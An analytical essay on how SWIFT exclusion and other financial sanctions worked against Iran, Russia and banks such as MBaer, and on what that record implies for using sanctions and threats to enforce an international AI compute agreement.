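Suppose a company in Kazan buys a machine from an Italian firm for €500,000. The company's bank keeps a euro account, known as a correspondent account, at a bank in Vienna. It sends the Vienna bank a SWIFT message with the amount and the payee. The Vienna bank confirms that the message is genuine and checks the names against sanctions lists, then takes €500,000 out of the account and pays the Italian firm's bank through Europe's settlement system. SWIFT carries only the instruction, and the money moves on the banks' own books.

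If SWIFT drops the bank in Kazan, it still has its euros in Vienna. It can send instructions by telephone or in writing, but somebody in Vienna has to verify each one by hand. That is worth doing for a tanker of oil worth $200 million, but hardly for a €5,000 box of valves. Many correspondent banks would rather close the account, since a bank without SWIFT looks like a legal risk.

Other financial sanctions go further. An asset freeze forbids the bank in Vienna to pay out, however the instruction arrives. The United States can also forbid American banks to hold accounts for a foreign bank, which shuts that bank out of most dollar payments. Governments usually impose several of these sanctions together, along with bans on particular goods, so it is hard to tell what the loss of SWIFT does by itself.

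### Iran, 2012 to 2018

SWIFT disconnected the Iranian banks on the EU's list on 17 March 2012. An EU embargo on Iranian oil took full effect that July, and American law was by then threatening foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. At $100 a barrel, the lost sales come to

1.4 million × $100 × 365 ≈ $51 billion a year.

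Much of the money from the remaining sales was stuck in accounts abroad.

The loss of SWIFT probably contributed less to this than the oil embargo and the American threats. Oil cargoes are big enough to justify special arrangements, and Iran's customers made them. India paid for part of its oil in rupees through a state-owned bank, and Turkey sent gold. Ordinary importers of machinery or medicine had a harder time. Iranian negotiators reportedly asked for SWIFT access to be among the first things restored, which suggests they thought the loss mattered.

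Iran agreed to interim limits on its nuclear programme in November 2013 and to the full deal in July 2015. It capped uranium enrichment and accepted inspections, and its banks began to reconnect to SWIFT in early 2016. Sanctions almost certainly helped. But Iranians had elected a president in 2013 who promised to negotiate, Israel had been threatening air strikes, and the United States had made a large concession by accepting that Iran could enrich uranium at all.

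President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. That November SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks again, this time without a European order, because the EU still supported the deal and objected to the American sanctions. Iran stayed within the deal's limits for about a year and then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, compared with the deal's limit of 3.67%. The United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and war broke out again in February 2026.

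The same penalty came before a concession in 2012 and before an escalation in 2018. The economic pressure was severe both times, but in 2012 Iran could expect relief if it complied, while in 2018 it lost access even though it had complied. Iran's experience gives a target even more reason to doubt a promise of relief than Sudan's does.

### Russia since 2022

Western politicians first threatened to cut Russia off from SWIFT in 2014, after it annexed Crimea (Shagina, *How Disastrous Would Disconnection From SWIFT Be for Russia?*, 2021). The threat was not very believable, and it did not prevent the full-scale invasion of February 2022. On the day of the invasion, President Biden said that exclusion was always an option but that the rest of Europe did not want it. European governments changed their minds within days.

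The early SWIFT bans on Russian banks had large gaps. Seven banks, including VTB, lost access on 12 March 2022. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, kept access until 14 June, when it and two others lost it. Gazprombank, which handled payments for gas, stayed connected.

The list is now much longer. The EU's 21st package of sanctions, adopted on 23 July 2026, brought the number of Russian banks under a "transaction ban" to more than 100, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026). A transaction ban forbids European firms to deal with a bank or provide it with messaging services. The package added 33 of those banks, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *EU adopts 21st Russia sanctions package* (2026). The package also froze the assets of 94 banks and other large financial institutions.

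On 16 November the EU froze the assets of nearly 50 more, Xinhua's *EU adds 113 individuals, entities to Russia sanctions list* (2026) reported. A week later the Commission proposed a 22nd package that would remove about 60 more banks from SWIFT, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy, sports* (2026). The original measures were far from a complete exclusion, since the EU still had this many banks to remove in the fifth year of the war.

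### Effects on Russian trade

Russian customs records from before the war list the bank used in most transactions. In *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, Jiao and Wei used these records to match trading firms to their main bank in 2017, then followed trade from 2020 to 2023. They compared firms trading the same product with the same country in the same month, such as an importer of Italian pumps that banked with VTB and another whose bank kept its access. Any European restriction on pumps would affect both importers, so the difference in their trade should come from their banks.

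| Event | Change in imports from the West | Change in exports to the West |
|---|---|---|
| Seven banks lose SWIFT, March 2022 | −24.2% | −18.9% |
| Sberbank and two others lose SWIFT, June 2022 | −36.7% | −17.3% |
| Western banks wind down their Russian business | −48.8% | −22.5% |

Much of the damage came from firms that stopped trading altogether. The June exclusions cut the number of importing firms by 13.3%. Firms used a single bank for nearly nine in ten of their trading relationships with foreign countries, so a firm that lost its bank had no second one ready.

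The percentages apply to firms that used the affected banks, and the effect on the country was smaller. The ten excluded banks handled about 24% of Russia's imports by value in 2016. Even at the higher of the two SWIFT estimates, the loss is

0.24 × 36.7% ≈ 9% of imports.

Western banks handled about 39%, and the same calculation gives 19%. Both estimates are rough, because they use old shares and because firms that kept their banks may have picked up some of the lost business. Both are small compared with the total fall in European sales to Russia, which the European Commission puts at 66% between 2021 and 2025. Bans on goods and companies' own decisions to leave must explain most of that fall.

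The Western banks' departure had about twice the effect of the SWIFT bans, even though their governments mostly had not required them to leave. Such overcompliance makes sanctions hard to target, but here it also made them stronger.

### Separating SWIFT from other sanctions

Jiao and Wei improve on the Iranian evidence by separating the effect of losing a bank from the effect of bans on goods. They can't as easily separate the loss of SWIFT from an asset freeze on the same bank. The United States blocked VTB and several others on the list in February 2022, before SWIFT dropped them, and blocked Sberbank in April, two months before Sberbank lost access to SWIFT. Jiao and Wei found that trade by Sberbank's customers began to fall before June and read this as anticipation of the cutoff, but the American asset freeze could also explain it.

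*The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data* (Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2024) examines payments through the euro area's main settlement system. EU sanctions reduced payments through the targeted Russian accounts after both 2014 and 2022, and SWIFT exclusion had the largest effect of the measures compared. No Russian bank had lost access to SWIFT when payments fell after 2014, so milder sanctions also had some effect. The data leave out payments that moved into other currencies.

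The question will now be even harder to study, because the July 2026 package combined transaction bans and asset freezes on a large scale, leaving few banks subject to only one of them.

These studies suggest that losing SWIFT measurably harms firms that depend on the excluded bank, and that the harm is greatest for small payments to countries that are enforcing the sanctions anyway. Neither case shows what exclusion would do without the other measures, because no government has tried exclusion alone.

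### Russian and Chinese alternatives

Russia's central bank built its own messaging system, the SPFS, after the threats of 2014. By 2021 it carried about a fifth of messages between banks inside Russia. At the start of 2024 it had roughly 550 users, including about 160 foreign ones from some 20 countries. The central bank has published little about it since, probably to protect the foreign users. In June 2024 the EU banned EU companies outside Russia from connecting to the SPFS, and that November the US Treasury warned foreign banks that joining it could expose them to sanctions. The system keeps domestic payments running, but foreign banks that want to keep their dollar business have good reason not to join.

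China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) is far bigger, and it settles payments in yuan as well as carrying messages about them. At the end of August 2026 it had 1,853 participants. Of these, 211 were direct participants, which hold accounts in the system, and the others go through them. Nearly 5,300 banks in 192 countries and regions had used it, according to 经济日报's *规模稳步增长，服务更多场景* (2026), a report in a Chinese state newspaper. CIPS processed 175 trillion yuan (about $24.6 trillion) in 2024, up 43% in a year, according to a state media figure repeated in The Daily Hodl's *China Processes 175,000,000,000,000 Yuan Across 189 Countries* (2025).

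That total overstates how much trade runs through CIPS. The People's Bank of China reported that banks settled 64.1 trillion yuan across borders for their customers in 2024, through all channels, so most of the CIPS figure is probably transfers among financial institutions. CIPS also isn't independent of SWIFT. FXC Intelligence (2026) notes that it still relies on SWIFT messages for a large proportion of its transactions, and that 73% of its indirect participants are in Asia. In trade finance on SWIFT itself, the dollar had 80.7% of the market in early 2026 and the yuan 8.5%, by Swift's *RMB Tracker* (2026). (That figure can't include trade that has left SWIFT.)

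Russia has been able to keep trading by using the yuan. Jiao and Wei found that wider use of non-Western currencies, above all the yuan, weakened the effect of financial sanctions on Russia's trade with non-Western countries, while barter made no significant difference. After the March 2022 exclusions, China's exports to Russia fell by 4.6%, while the EU's fell by 24%. China's share of Russia's imports rose from about a fifth in 2019 to about half by 2023.

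Fear of being cut off from the dollar has disrupted this trade most. In December 2023 President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that helped Russia's military industry, and through 2024 many Chinese and Turkish banks delayed or refused Russian payments. A Russian importer could still reach a Chinese bank, but the bank refused the payment because it did not want to lose access to dollar clearing in New York.

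### Whether Russia changed course

Russia was still attacking Ukrainian cities in November 2026, more than four years after its banks began to lose access, so exclusion has so far failed to change the government's conduct. The Commission argues that sanctions also limit what Russia can afford. It reports that Russia's output shrank by 0.2% in the first quarter of 2026 and that the country has spent more than two-thirds of the liquid assets in its sovereign wealth fund. The Commission is judging its own policy, but weakening an army's budget is a sensible aim whether or not the government ever gives in.

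That defence applies poorly to AI, because a war uses up imports every day, while a laboratory that already has its chips needs little from abroad to finish a training run. A payment ban would therefore mainly raise the price of smuggled chips and make it harder to pay for computing power rented abroad.

### The collapse of MBaer

The Swiss bank MBaer stopped fighting for its licence a day after the US Treasury proposed to cut it off from dollars. The bank had faced a far weaker measure than Russia's banks did. *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding MBaer Merchant Bank AG*, from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office, was only a draft rule, open for public comment.

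The proposal was only part of the reason the bank collapsed. FINMA (2026), the Swiss financial regulator, had withdrawn the bank's licence three weeks earlier, but a court had suspended that decision during the appeal and forbidden FINMA to announce it. FINMA had found that 80% of the bank's client relationships carried increased risk, that 98% of the assets it had most recently taken in came from high-risk clients, and that the bank had helped clients get around asset freezes. MBaer was therefore appealing from a very weak position when the Americans intervened.

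Other banks have suffered after similar American accusations. Latvia's ABLV shut in 2018 after one, according to AML Intelligence. The Mexican bank CIBanco sued over another in 2025 and dropped the suit within months, citing the harm the allegations had done to its business, according to Mexico Business News' *CIBanco Drops Lawsuit Against US Treasury, FinCEN* (2025).

A bank depends on other banks being willing to deal with it, and they can stop in a day. Kayhan Life's *Swiss to Wind Down Private Bank That US Accused of Money Laundering* reported that after MBaer lost its licence, it could pay out only in Swiss francs, up to 100,000 per client. A government, by contrast, has its own currency, a police force and taxpayers who can't leave. Russia's big banks lost more than MBaer was threatened with, and they stayed open because the state supported them.

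A commercial AI company is more like MBaer than Russia. It depends on investors, cloud providers and paying customers, and Anthropic reached an agreement with the US government within 18 days of losing two products. Threats against companies may therefore work where threats against their governments don't, until a government decides a laboratory is too important to let fail.

### How often sanctions succeed

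The standard study is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (third edition, 2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted, and again from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. On that measure, 70 of 204 cases (34%) between 1914 and 2000 succeeded.

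The success rate of sanctions depends heavily on the demand. It was 51% for modest changes in policy, about 30% for major changes, and 21% for stopping a military adventure. Sanctions also worked better against friends than against enemies. A coalition asking a friendly state to admit inspectors to one data centre could hope for a rate near 51%, but one asking a rival to give up its most advanced AI programme should expect one of the lower rates.

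The political scientist Robert Pape thought even a third was far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he reexamined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in the study's previous edition. He judged that force or the threat of force had settled 18 of them, that the target had never conceded in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that three could not be determined. That left five successes, or about 4% of the 115 cases.

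Elliott replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions can replace force, while she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions contribute to a result. With a 3 for the outcome and a 3 for the contribution, Iran's nuclear deal would score 9 on her team's scale and count as a success. Pape would probably have excluded it, because Iran also faced the threat of air strikes. Elliott's question is more relevant to the MIRI draft, which relies on sanctions as a step before force. A coalition that has ruled out force should give more weight to Pape's number.

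Both counts also leave out cases in which the threat worked and the sender never had to impose the sanction. They include only cases in which the target had already heard the threat and gone ahead. Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and colleagues built a newer dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, to fix this. It contains about 1,400 cases from 1945 to 2005, and in roughly four in ten the sender made a threat and imposed nothing. Daniel Drezner (2003) had found in a study of American cases that disputes that ended at the threat stage brought larger concessions on average.

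This is encouraging for an AI agreement, which would work mostly by threat, but less so than it seems, because many of the cases are disputes over tariffs or product standards, where a government gives up little by conceding. Also, no dataset can include the governments that never considered a violation because they knew the penalty, so the data would miss most of the success of a standing rule like a compute limit.

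### When a threat is enough

A government weighing a violation has to think about more than the size of the penalty. The coalition might not find out, or might find out and do nothing, and the target might evade part of the penalty. A threat deters a government that weighs costs and gains in this way if

chance of detection × chance of imposition × cost left after evasion > gain from violating.

The numbers that follow are invented to show how the terms interact. Suppose a secret training run is worth 100 to a government, and a full cutoff would cost it 400. It puts the chance of detection at 0.5 and the chance that the coalition then acts at 0.3. The expected cost is

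0.5 × 0.3 × 400 = 60,

so the government goes ahead, although the penalty is four times the prize. If it comes to believe that the coalition would act with a chance of 0.6, the result is

0.5 × 0.6 × 400 = 120,

and the threat works. If it then finds a way to evade a quarter of the cost, through smuggled chips or payments in yuan, it faces

0.5 × 0.6 × 300 = 90,

and goes ahead again.

A threat's deterrent effect depends on the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of imposing it, so doubling either helps equally, and a coalition may find it easier to double the chance. Deterrence also depends on how likely the target thinks the penalty is. In 2022 Europe was much more likely to exclude Russian banks than Moscow had reason to think, so the threat did little to deter Moscow.

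An AI violation differs from most others because the gain is hard to take back. Suppose the violator apologises and surrenders its chips when the cost has reached only 100 of the 400, and the coalition then lifts the cutoff. The expected cost in the second calculation drops to 30, and the violator may still have a copy of the trained model. A penalty that ends on compliance is easier to negotiate over and fairer to civilians, but it deters less when the violator can keep what it gained. The coalition could lift the cutoff only if the violator deletes the weights, but inspectors have no reliable way to confirm that every copy is gone.

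### Three kinds of target

The same invented gain of 100 and cost of 400 give different results for different countries.

| | Small non-party | Middle power | Great power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of imposition | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Cost left after evasion | 300 | 300 | 200 |
| Expected cost | 135 | 90 | 20 |
| Deterred? | Yes | No, narrowly | No |

A coalition loses little by cutting off a small country, so the threat is easy to believe. Detection is the weak point, because a site with a thousand H100s can look like a hotel from above. If the chance of finding it fell to 0.3, the expected penalty would be 81, which is too low to deter. Spending on inspections and whistleblower rewards would do more here than a harsher penalty.

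A middle power is a more valuable customer, and its friends in the coalition would argue for leniency. In the example it is close to being deterred, and raising the chance of detection to 0.6 would be enough to deter it, since 0.6 × 0.6 × 300 = 108. Promising it chips for compliance would also help, because it would lose them if it cheated.

No adjustment of this size works on a great power, which can make some of what the coalition withholds and buy more through third countries. Even if the coalition were certain to act, the expected loss would be 0.5 × 1 × 200 = 100, which only equals the gain. Certainty is also implausible, because a great power can retaliate against the coalition. The Security Council can't act in the coalition's place, because the great power has a veto there.

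### Retaliation between great powers

The United States and China tested each other's chokepoints in 2025. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced high tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earth metals and the magnets made from them. China makes about 90% of these magnets, which are used in car motors, disk drives and missiles. The two governments agreed a truce in May, but licences arrived slowly, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it lacked magnets.

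In late May the US government told the three leading suppliers of chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, that they needed licences to sell to China. Engineers can't design advanced chips without this software, and Chinese substitutes were well behind, so this was about as strong a chokepoint as the United States had. Negotiators met in London in June, and China agreed to issue its export licences faster. On 2 July the United States dropped the software restrictions, about five weeks after imposing them.

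The dispute that autumn over the US subsidiary rule and China's wider rare earth controls ended similarly, with both sides suspending their measures for a year.

The software ban arguably worked, because it got magnet shipments moving again. China's controls also worked, since they made Washington give up a restriction it otherwise had reason to keep. Each government could hurt the other badly, and neither was willing to bear the damage for more than a few weeks. If the United States had been using the software ban to stop a Chinese training run, Beijing would have known that restricting magnet exports could get it lifted.

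The analogy is limited because the 2025 dispute was about tariffs, and both governments were using their controls to bargain. A government that believed a training run might kill everyone would put up with a shortage of magnets for much longer. The chance that governments would impose sanctions on a great power therefore depends on how many leaders hold that belief at the time, which a target can't easily know in advance.

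Governments have shown the same caution in finance. In 2012 the United States cut the Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank, off from the dollar for dealing with Iran. China kept using Kunlun for its Iranian trade, since further sanctions could do the bank little more harm. No government has cut off one of China's largest banks in this way. In August 2026 the United States was threatening countries that traded with Iran, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent declined to say whether it would sanction Chinese banks, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian analyst warns US financial threats against Iran's partners risk dollar*.

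If the United States and China both joined an AI agreement, the threat of retaliation could help to enforce it, but only if each remained dependent on the other. Since 2025 both have been spending heavily to become less dependent, the United States on rare earth mines and magnet factories and China on chips and chip design software.
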